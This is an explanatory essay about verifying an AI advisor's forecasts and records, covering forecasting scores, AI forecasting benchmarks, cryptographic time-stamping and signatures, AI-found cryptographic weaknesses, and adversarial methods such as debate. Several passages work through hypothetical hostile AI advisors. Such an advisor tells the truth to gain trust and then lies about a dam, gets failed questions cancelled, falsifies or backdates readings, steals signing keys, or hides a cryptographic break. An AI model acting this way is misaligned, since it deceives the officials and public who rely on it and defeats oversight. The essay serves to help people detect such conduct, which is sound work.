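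In the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart sorted days by both forecasters' predictions. Suppose that on a hundred days one forecaster says 70% and the other says 40%. It can't rain on both 70% and 40% of those days, so at least one forecaster must be wrong. When one forecaster knows the truth, an ignorant rival can pass only in a narrow set of cases.

A weakness of this comparison is that it assumes one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. After twenty days, ten of them wet, the comparison favours the first by about 18,000 to 1. Both forecasters are wrong, and the ratio shows only that the second is much worse.

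Two ignorant forecasters can also both pass a comparison. Barreras and Riascos design a contract that pays each expert the difference between their Brier scores plus a small bonus. An ignorant expert will refuse it for fear that the other is informed. But if both give the same forecasts, the difference is zero and both collect the bonus. Two copies of one AI system could give matching forecasts without communicating.

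The theorems mean that an AI advisor's good calibration on a test it knew about is weak evidence of knowledge, but track records can still be useful. The man who says 50% every morning is calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.25, and a forecaster who scores 0.10 on the same questions clearly knows something he doesn't. So the minister should ask how much better her advisor scores than the best simple alternative.

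The theorems are also about people who know nothing and pretend to know a lot, which is a different danger from the one she faces. Her advisor may know a great deal, and none of these tests can show that it will say what it knows next time.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on short-term questions with clear answers. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from forecasting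 and betting sites. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the typical superforecaster on questions from those sites.

"Indistinguishable" partly reflects how uncertain the scores are. The institute also collected its human forecasts in 2024 and compares them with recent AI forecasts on other questions by adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

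Good Judgment also asks whether the systems are forecasting at all. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for many questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost perfectly. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that 442 sets were less accurate than the prices and none were more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the prices, which the superforecasters had also seen.

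ForecastBench's own simple models do much better when they are given the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more elaborate system that did worse than the market, but improved on the market's forecasts when combined with them. The minister has no market price for her dam, so an advisor whose record depends on such prices could do much worse on the question she cares about.

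Results are similar in tournaments where bots cannot copy human forecasts. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, but the lead was small enough to be luck. The website hid the professionals' forecasts. A year earlier, the professionals had won easily.

On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the seasonal tournament, which is open to people and machines. AIs also came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. One tournament involves plenty of luck, and the people who enter it aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster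 who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches.

A developer can produce a far longer record in an afternoon by asking a system about past events, but such a record deserves much less trust than forecasts made before the outcomes occurred. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that several claims to have matched superforecasters rest on tests of this kind, in which information about the outcome can leak into the material the system reads.

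### "What if" questions and distant ones

The minister usually wants a *conditional* forecast, such as what will happen if she lowers the pond. A later post on Astral Codex Ten, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff, who are preparing a better test, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

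Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead her. Suppose owners usually lower the pond behind a dam when they have found cracks in it. Dams with lowered ponds will fail more often than others, even though lowering the pond makes a dam safer. The advisor could truthfully say, "If you lower the pond this year, the dam is more likely to fail," and its forecasts would score well, but she would be wrong to conclude that she should keep the pond full.

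She needs a *causal* forecast, which compares two futures that differ only in what she does. An AI system could approximate one by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant facts, such as whether there are cracks. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can fail if the forecaster leaves out the fact that matters.

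Nobody can score a causal forecast about the real world directly, because a decision is either made or not made, and we see only one of the two futures. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can save a game, play it forward many times, then go back, change one decision and play it forward again. They will then know the true effect of the decision and can measure how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones. The gap might be different outside the game, where the rules aren't written down. Still, if an AI system failed in Freeciv, the minister would have a good reason to distrust its causal claims about her dam.

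Long-range forecasts have hardly any track record. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about dangers to humanity over many decades. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on them. Those scores don't show who is right about the rest of the century.

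Agreement between forecasters is a weak substitute for resolved forecasts, because the forecasters may share the same mistakes. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, but they had all read much the same evidence. According to one of the systems, the question might be impossible to settle even in 2040, because the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population.

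Forecasters can also make the same mistake for years. Leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Earlier this summer, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems this year. OpenAI says its model has since solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem. A single surprise proves little, since 5% events do happen, but one mistaken assumption can make many forecasts wrong at once.

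The minister can sometimes test a long-range claim by asking for short-term predictions that follow from it. If the advisor says the ground under the dam will stay strong for thirty years, she can ask what pressure each gauge should show next spring if that is true. A wrong prediction counts against the long-range claim, but a correct one supports it only if weakening ground would have produced different readings by then.

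### Two hundred true answers and one lie

Suppose the advisor answers 200 checkable questions honestly, with an average Brier score of 0.10. The minister then asks whether the dam will fail within ten years. The advisor thinks the chance is 60% but says 5%.

| | Average if it says 60% | Average if it says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The dam fails | 0.1003 | 0.1040 |
| The dam holds | 0.1013 | 0.0995 |

The lie worsens the advisor's record by less than 0.004 if the dam fails, and improves it if the dam holds. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put a year of progress in AI forecasting at about 0.017. The lie doesn't affect the record until the outcome is known, and the town in the valley remains at risk in the meantime.

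An average forecasting score gives every question equal weight. That works for a tournament, but a minister cares much more about some questions than others, such as whether a dam will fail. She could give the dam question a hundred times the weight of the others, but a wrong forecast would still lower the advisor's score only after the flood had happened.

An advisor might even answer the 200 questions honestly so that the lie will be believed. Joel Sobel analysed this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a decision-maker repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend, with the same aims, or an enemy, with opposite ones. After each decision she finds out whether the advice was true. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth about minor decisions, because doing so gains her trust, and to lie once a decision is important enough. It can do this only once, because the lie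 exposes it as an enemy.

Suppose a hostile advisor would gain $1 million from a lie about a pump and $500 million from a lie about the town. If it lied about a pump, the minister would stop listening and it would lose its chance at the $500 million. It therefore tells the truth about every pump, just as a friendly advisor would. In the odds formula, *t* and *f* are both 1, so the minister can't learn which kind of advisor she has from 200 honest answers about pumps, though they do show that it understands pumps. In Sobel's model, the enemy sometimes lies earlier, so each true report can raise her trust a little, but the enemy also benefits from that trust.

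The example assumes an advisor that plans ahead and wants something she doesn't. Many advisors aren't like that, and for them a good record is a better guide. But she can't tell from the record which kind of advisor she has.

She can partly solve this if the advisor can't tell which question matters. She could take the old records of forty dams, half of which later failed, add the current records of her own dam, remove the names and ask for forty-one forecasts. A system that lied about her dam would also have to lie about similar ones, which would lower its score. Her advisor would recognise its own data, so she would have to use another system that has never worked on her dam and doesn't recognise the old cases.

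### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scoring can also penalise an honest warning. If the advisor gives the dam a 70% chance of failing this year, the minister will probably drain the pond. If the dam then holds, the advisor gets a poor score of 0.49, while a complacent rival who said 5% gets an excellent 0.0025. The minister could ask for the chance of failure if she does nothing, but nobody can score that forecast once she drains the pond. A better question would be what the advisor expects engineers to find when the pond is empty, such as a crack in a particular place.

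Some forecasts come true because people believe them. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction and still be right. But more than one forecast may be right. Suppose that if a trusted advisor puts the chance of a run on a bank at 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if the advisor puts it at 80%, enough customers withdraw their money to make it 80%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the advisor can choose whether the bank is likely to survive and keep a perfect record for honesty either way.

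This matters more as one system advises more people. The Straits Times reports that Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government and that customers already use its forecasts when trading. A forecast in a sealed envelope can test whether an advisor understands the bank without frightening the bank's customers. The test doesn't help if the advisor can influence those customers in other ways.

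### Who decides what happened

*Resolution* is the time and rule for judging a forecast right or wrong. An advisor that can't foresee or change an event may still influence the forecast's resolution. For example, someone in Paris changed the official temperature reading by heating the thermometer, without changing the weather.

Polymarket settled some bets on the war in Ukraine using a front-line map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In November 2025 the institute said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the map overnight, and that it had removed the edit by the next morning. According to press reports, the edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad at about the time a bet on the town was due to resolve. The timing suggests that the edit was meant to influence the bet, but doesn't prove it. A single person with access to the map could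 make a false forecast look true for a few hours, long enough to settle a bet.

Very short contracts have a related weakness. Like the Paris bets, a bet on whether Bitcoin will be worth more in five minutes depends on a single moment. A trader who has staked enough on the answer could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to change the result, and profit overall even if those trades lose money.

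Forecasts can also be hard to resolve because people disagree about what a word means. In 2025 Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a black jacket that many journalists called a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed bets, even if they have money on the result, and they decided that the jacket didn't count.

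Organisers often cancel questions whose wording turns out to be unclear. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament for bots. This is reasonable when a neutral organiser does it, but a forecaster could use it to hide failures. Suppose an advisor gives each of 200 events a 90% chance and only 160 happen. It is badly overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.17. If it can get 20 of its 40 failures cancelled as unclear, then 160 of the remaining 180 events happened, or 89%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated and its Brier score improves to about 0.10.

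The minister should therefore write down, before she hears the forecast, which source will be used to settle the question, on what date, and who will judge the result. The advisor should have no say in these choices. She should also count the cancelled questions. If the advisor was on course to be wrong on most of them, the score overstates the advisor's accuracy.

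## Signed and time-stamped records

The minister's written rules for judging a forecast help her only if nobody can secretly change the rules or the forecast afterwards. If both are on a computer that her advisor maintains, the advisor could change a forecast of a 5% chance of failure to 70% on the night the dam breaks. Cryptography can't stop somebody editing a file, but it can make the edit impossible to hide. It protects false statements in a signed file as well as true ones.

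### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 binary digits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in a long report changes about half the binary digits, in a way nobody knows how to predict. If the minister copies a report's hash into her notebook, she can later hash the version on the computer and see whether the hashes match.

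A forger who wants to replace a report whose hash the recipient already holds needs another file with the same hash. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The task is easier if the forger also wrote the original, because it can prepare many versions of a reassuring report and many of an alarming one, look for a pair with the same hash (a *collision*), and later produce whichever suits it. After 2¹²⁸ attempts there are about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, so there is a good chance that two match. A machine making a billion trillion attempts a second would need about 11 billion years to make that many attempts.

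A hash doesn't show who wrote a file, so people use a *digital signature* for that. It needs two linked numbers: a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*, this lets a verifier confirm that a credential came from a trusted issuer and that its contents are intact. But the check itself identifies only a key, so the minister has to find out for herself whose key it is and who else can use it.

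### Haber and Stornetta's chain

Signatures don't prevent back-dating. An advisor could write a warning the day after a flood, set its clock back a month and sign the warning. A date stamp from an office the advisor doesn't control would help.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a method that would work even if the office helped the forger. Their main scheme works like this:

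1. A customer sends the office the hash of a document, so the office never sees the document itself.
2. The office returns a signed certificate containing a serial number, the time, the customer's name, the hash, and a second hash that links it to the previous certificate.
3. When the next request arrives, the office tells the earlier customer who made it.

Suppose the office issues certificate 500 on Monday and 501 on Tuesday. To insert a document between them on Friday, it would have to change the link inside 501, which another customer already holds, and every later link. The customers don't have to trust the office, but they have to keep their certificates, and anyone who doubts a date has to ask the neighbouring customers for theirs. The office could still invent a long run of fake customers and hope the person checking gives up before reaching a real one.

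Their other scheme does not need the office. The document's hash determines a random selection of several group members, who each sign and date the document. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the members would cheat and ten are selected. The chance that all ten would cheat is one in ten billion. However, a forger can keep making small changes to the document and rehashing it, and a computer can easily make ten billion attempts. With thirty signers, the forger would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

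The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To rewrite an old part of the chain unnoticed, a forger would have to replace newspapers in libraries worldwide.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the general principle. To show that a document existed before a certain moment, its owner must cause a public event that depends on it, such as printing its hash. The document must contain something nobody could have predicted before a certain moment to show that it was made after it. For example, a file that combines a gauge reading with this morning's lottery numbers can't be older than this morning, although the reading itself can be.

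They also greatly reduced how much the office has to publish by arranging hashes in a tree. The office hashes documents in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one number, the *root*, is left. A million documents can share one published root, and the owner of any of them needs only about 20 other hashes to show that it was included.

### Logs that anyone can inspect

Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree to monitor the companies that sign certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers proposed that issuers enter their certificates in public logs, and Chrome has required this for new certificates since 2018.

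The operator of a log regularly signs the root of its tree. It can then give anyone a short proof that a certificate is in the log, and another that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. An operator that deleted or altered an old entry couldn't produce the second proof. An operator could still show one tree to its victim and another to everyone else, so people in different places have to compare the roots they receive.

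Logs can contain false certificates as well as genuine ones, so website owners have to check them for certificates they didn't request. In 2015 Google found one for its own address that a Symantec-owned company had issued without permission. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer made twelve unauthorised certificates for one of the best-known addresses of Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure. Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, although they had been in the public logs.

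The minister could keep her dam's readings in a log like this. The town council, the opposition and a local newspaper would each need a copy of every root, and at least one of them would have to check it.

### What a valid record leaves open

A valid signed and time-stamped record shows which key signed it, that nobody has changed it since, and that it existed by the date of the time stamp. It does not show that the contents were true when it was signed.

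A signed record removes only part of *f* in the odds formula. Suppose a failing dam would produce a normal-looking file 18 times in 100. In ten of those cases, the advisor's software falsifies the reading before it is signed, and in the other eight, somebody edits the file later. A signature eliminates those eight, so if *t* is 0.9, the file multiplies the odds that the dam is safe by 9 instead of 5.

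She can reduce the other ten by having the reading signed as close to the gauge as possible. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for treaties limiting underground nuclear tests. Each side would put seismometers on the other's territory. The monitoring country feared that its host would substitute a recording of quiet ground, and the host feared that a coded transmission might carry stolen secrets along with the readings. The host therefore wanted to be able to read everything that was sent.

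Simmons proposed sealing the seismometers and the signing device together in a borehole. The unit would send its readings unencrypted, each with a signature, so the host could read and check every message but not forge one. The seismometers would also detect anyone digging towards them. Since the country that built the unit might keep a copy of the private key and fake the record of an explosion, Simmons also proposed requiring signatures from keys held by different parties.

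Neither side could then alter a reading, but the host could still alter what reached the sensor. In 1966 American scientists set off a nuclear device inside a salt cavity in Mississippi to test how well the cavity would muffle the explosion, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock salt. Simmons's sealed unit would have put a valid signature on the weak signal.

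The network that monitors for nuclear tests uses other safeguards besides signatures. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked vaults with switches that report intrusions, checks on the data, and analysts who watch for sudden changes in background noise and compare signals across stations. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* reports that 307 of the planned 321 facilities now send data. If someone shook the ground beside one sensor, the lack of a matching signal at the others would be a reason to doubt the recording.

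### A genuine signature on a false photograph

Content Credentials authenticate pictures in roughly the way that Simmons's unit authenticated vibration data. A coalition including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed the underlying standard, C2PA. A camera signs a hash of each photograph together with details such as the time, and editing programs can add signed records of later changes.

Nikon (2025) introduced the feature on its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had used it to sign a picture that the signing camera never took. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how he did it with two Z6IIIs, only one of which could sign. He used the other to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved the memory card to the signing camera, which could blend an existing file with a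 new exposure. He selected the graphic and took the new exposure with the lens cap on, so it added nothing visible. The camera signed the result, and an official checking website accepted it.

The camera had not checked whether the first file was authentic, as Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* points out. Nikon suspended the service and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* explains that repairing the camera would not have been enough, because pictures that people had already signed by this trick would still have passed the check. The revocation also covered genuine photographs, since their signatures were no different.

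Software fixes cannot fully prevent the simpler trick of photographing a fake image on a screen. The signature is still correct, because the camera did take that picture at that time. Some Sony cameras also record depth, which can reveal a flat screen but not a staged scene. Similarly, a signature on a satellite image doesn't prove that the image is real, because somebody could have faked it before signing it.

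Many devices now support the standard, but websites often remove the credentials. Leica, Sony, Canon and Nikon have built it into some of their cameras, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to every photograph. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and that sign was in the description. Most genuine pictures still reach people without credentials, so the minister can infer very little when a picture lacks them.

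### Sealed envelopes

An advisor can also use a hash to record a prediction without revealing it, for example when predicting publicly that a bank will fail could start a run on it. The advisor adds a long random number to the prediction and publishes the hash of both, which is called a *commitment*. When the outcome is known, the advisor reveals the prediction and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash.

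A random number added before hashing stops people from working out the contents by hashing likely guesses until one matches. On 29 November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, published the hash of an unreleased paper's title without adding a random number. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* records that somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning.

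An advisor can't rewrite a prediction it has committed to, but it may also have committed to the opposite one. The swindler who sent share tips to 1,024 people could publish hashes of 1,024 predictions and reveal only the one that came true. The minister should therefore allow one commitment for each question, number the commitments in a public log, and treat as wrong any prediction the advisor refuses to reveal.

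Commitments are perhaps most useful for data. Her advisor could publish a hash of the day's gauge readings every evening, while a surveyor measures the same water levels by hand on 60 days of the year, without the advisor knowing which days. If the advisor falsified the readings on 5% of days, the surveyor would have a 95% chance of having measured on at least one of them. Without the hashes, the advisor could correct the readings for the surveyor's days as soon as it learned the dates.

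### Stolen keys and willing signatories

An advisor that wants to forge a record will probably try to obtain a key before it tries to break the cryptography itself. According to Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), direct breaks of well-established cryptography are exceedingly rare. Attackers instead look for accidental clues, such as how long a device takes to sign, much as worn buttons on a keypad reveal the digits of its code.

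Cameras had this weakness long before Content Credentials. In 2010 and 2011 ElcomSoft, a Russian security company, extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras and put valid signatures on doctored pictures. The builders of Stuxnet signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows treated those parts as legitimate. AI makes such attacks easier. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries. The minister's advisor may not need such an error if it maintains the computer that holds the key.

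Time-stamps limit the damage from a stolen signing key. Somebody who steals the key in June can sign anything from then on, but can't insert a record into the March part of the chain. If the minister knows when the key was stolen, she can go on trusting records from before then.

An advisor could get a genuine signature on a false reading by bribing an official, threatening her, or convincing her that the reading is true. Requiring three officials to sign helps only if they don't all rely on the same summary from the advisor.

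### A stronger mathematician

Nobody has proved that forging a digital signature is hard. People trust these schemes because many able mathematicians have failed to break them, which is less reassuring if the advisor is a better mathematician than any of them. In The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), analysts explain that if P equals NP, a polynomial-time method for deriving private keys must exist, although it might be too slow to use. Even if P and NP differ, any particular scheme could still be open to a fast attack.

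In the summer of 2026, an AI model found an unexpected weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an American signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics and built an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work of recovering a key for a small practice version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Recovering that key takes less than four hours on a large server, and an attacker can then use it to sign messages that pass as the victim's, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). For the two full-sized versions, the estimated work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which is still far out of reach. HAWK's developers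 withdrew it the next day, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), was struck by how ordinary the model's techniques were: it had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. He thinks AI is well suited to this kind of work, and that too few people have studied even the older public-key schemes to be certain that no good attacks remain.

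In November Anthropic published a broader result about *structured lattices*, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie ML-DSA, one of the new American signature standards. It showed how a quantum computer could solve some of the underlying problems much faster than anyone expected, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by independent cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard version this way. The cryptographers expect somebody to improve the attack soon, but they don't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised current users to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry was more likely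 to harm them. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

OpenAI's October claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to assess. The hypothesis is a long-standing assumption that the work needed to solve a basic logic problem must grow exponentially with its size. A computer had checked the proof in Lean, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine it. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that OpenAI told one reviewer it had looked for consequences for encryption and was reasonably confident there was no break. By the end of November, however, the CIRG cryptographers were referring to new attacks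 on structured lattices that used the disproof and needed no quantum computer, though the gain was slight.

Published results may also lag behind what the laboratories know. In early December, the US National Security Agency and a group of technology companies urged everyone to replace older cryptography quickly. Mowshowitz writes that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. Google and Mozilla then announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used signature method that the C2PA standard also allows. Nobody has publicly broken P-256 on an ordinary computer, but an advisor that had found a way to do so would have good reason to conceal it.

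Hashes look safer than signatures. A signature scheme needs a mathematical structure that is easy to work with in one direction and hard in the other, and Green notes that people have found only a handful of these. Designers of hash functions and ordinary ciphers can make the calculation as messy as they like. Anthropic's other main result in July, against a weakened version of the cipher AES, made an existing attack up to 800 times faster. With a similar gain against SHA-256, the imaginary machine would still need over 13 million years to find a collision. But an attack that halved the exponent, as the HAWK attack roughly did, would let the same machine find one in a fraction of a second.

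An attack that halved the strength of a 256-bit hash would still leave 128 bits, enough to stop a forger from replacing an honest file whose hash was already in the newspaper. But it would let an advisor prepare two versions of its own report with the same hash. The minister should therefore add a random number to each report before anyone hashes it, because the advisor can't search for a matching pair without knowing the number.

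She can also use signatures that depend only on hash functions, such as the SLH-DSA standard, which the lattice attack doesn't affect. For records that have to last as long as the dam, she should have the whole archive hashed again with a newer function every few years and publish the new root. Engineers had time to do this with SHA-1, an older hash function, because researchers described a theoretical weakness in it in 2005 and nobody produced two files with the same hash until 2017. An advisor that found a weakness in SHA-256 by itself might not give her twelve years' notice, so she should also publish a second root now, made with a hash function of a different design.

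## Courts, cross-examination and opposed experts

Hashes and signatures preserve whatever the advisor wrote, including any falsehoods, which the minister may know too little to notice. Someone who would be harmed if the minister believed a falsehood has a reason to look for it. Courts have long relied on this incentive because a judge or jury usually knows less about a disputed event than either side does.

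Suppose the town below the dam sues the owner to have the pond drained, and the owner's main evidence is the AI advisor's report that the dam is safe.

### What each legal device costs a fabricator

In American civil cases, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before the trial. The town could demand the raw gauge data, repair orders, emails and earlier drafts of the report. An owner who forged one week's readings would also have to forge everything that mentions them, including records that other companies hold. If the owner deliberately destroys electronic records, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. But the owner can also hand over a million pages in the hope that the town will miss the revealing one.

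A witness under oath in an American federal court faces up to five years in prison for perjury. This threat deters only people who know they are lying. An engineer who sincerely repeats the advisor's false summary commits no crime, and nobody can imprison the advisor.

The side offering a recording or document must authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim. Federal courts require little proof of this, and a witness who recognises her sister's voice may be enough. For the output of a machine or process, Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence accepts proof that the process produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this confuses authenticity with reliability. The water levels displayed at Taum Sauk, for example, were authentic but wrong.

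A chain of custody lists everyone who has held an item between its collection and the courtroom. To swap a soil sample, a fabricator has to corrupt somebody on the list or break the sample's seal without leaving a trace. The list does not protect against tampering before the first entry, such as draining the ground before anyone takes the sample.

Cross-examination forces a witness to answer an opponent's questions. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln defended a man accused of murder. A witness claimed to have seen the blow at night, from about 150 feet away, by the light of a high moon. Lincoln had him repeat this, then produced an almanac showing that the moon had been low in the sky, and the jury acquitted. To survive cross-examination, an invented detail has to fit every record the opponent might check. A capable AI system would probably check those records before inventing the detail.

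Hostile questions can also lead truthful witnesses into error. In 2003 the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne reported that most of the five- and six-year-olds they cross-examined about a visit to a police station changed their earlier answers, including correct ones.

When there are opposing experts, a fabricator has to face somebody who knows the subject, but the experts' own opinions may depend on who hired them. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence.

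### When rivals reveal everything

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who each want to sway her. In their model, people can hide facts but not forge them. Suppose the minister would spend $40 million on repairs if she knew all the facts. The owner wants her to spend less, the town wants her to spend more, and both have all the facts. If she is about to spend less than $40 million, the town gains by showing her everything, and if she is about to spend more, the owner does. She therefore ends up spending $40 million, even if she never suspects anyone of hiding anything. With a single advisor, she has to assume that any facts he withholds would hurt his case.

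This result depends on several assumptions:

- **Opposed interests:** for every wrong decision, somebody involved must prefer the right one. If the government pays for the repairs, the owner and the town might both want too much, and neither would show her the reassuring facts.
- **Equal access to evidence:** the town can't reveal gauge readings it has never seen.
- **No collusion:** the owner must not be able to buy the town's silence.

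Hyun Song Shin (1998) dropped the assumption that both sides have all the facts. He compared a decision-maker who investigates for herself with one who listens to two opposed parties, and found that the one who listens does better, even if her own investigation would be as good as theirs. Her advantage comes from choosing which side must prove its case.

Suppose the dam is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The owner has a 90% chance of holding proof of its true state and the town has a 50% chance, and each shows only proof that helps its side. The minister then sees no proof 10% of the time if the dam is safe and 50% of the time if it is unsafe, so when she sees none, the odds are 5 to 1 that it is unsafe. If she treats it as unsafe in those cases, she is wrong only when the dam is safe and the owner lacks proof, which happens in 5% of all cases. If she instead investigated alone, with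 a 70% chance of finding proof, and guessed when she found none, she would be wrong in 15% of all cases.

In this example, the advantage disappears if both sides have a 70% chance of holding proof. She also has to know which side is better informed. That is easy when the owner's AI system runs the dam, so she should make the owner prove that the dam is safe.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) argued that paying two one-sided advocates can produce more effort than paying one neutral investigator. Suppose a minister planning a dam offers a consultant a bonus if the findings change her plan. After finding a reason to raise the dam, the consultant has no incentive to look for a reason to lower it, because the two would cancel out and the bonus would disappear. If she hires one consultant for each side, both have a reason to keep looking. Each will also hide evidence that hurts its case,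 so she depends on the other to find it.

### Two AI systems before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge and rewarding the one the judge prefers. Its central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Unlike lawyers, the systems can choose what to argue for, and may agree with each other.

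A short debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge to check. Suppose the advisor reports how much water seeped through the dam over 1,024 days, and a rival system disputes the total.

1. The advisor gives a separate total for each half of the period.
2. The rival picks the half it thinks is wrong.
3. They divide that half again, and so on.

After ten rounds the debaters disagree about a single day, and the minister looks up that day's reading. In theory, perfect debaters could settle the same very large class of mathematical questions that Shamir's random questioning can settle.

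The reading the judge looks up has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. In their small experiment, debaters showed a simple image classifier a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the debaters could not fake the pixels.

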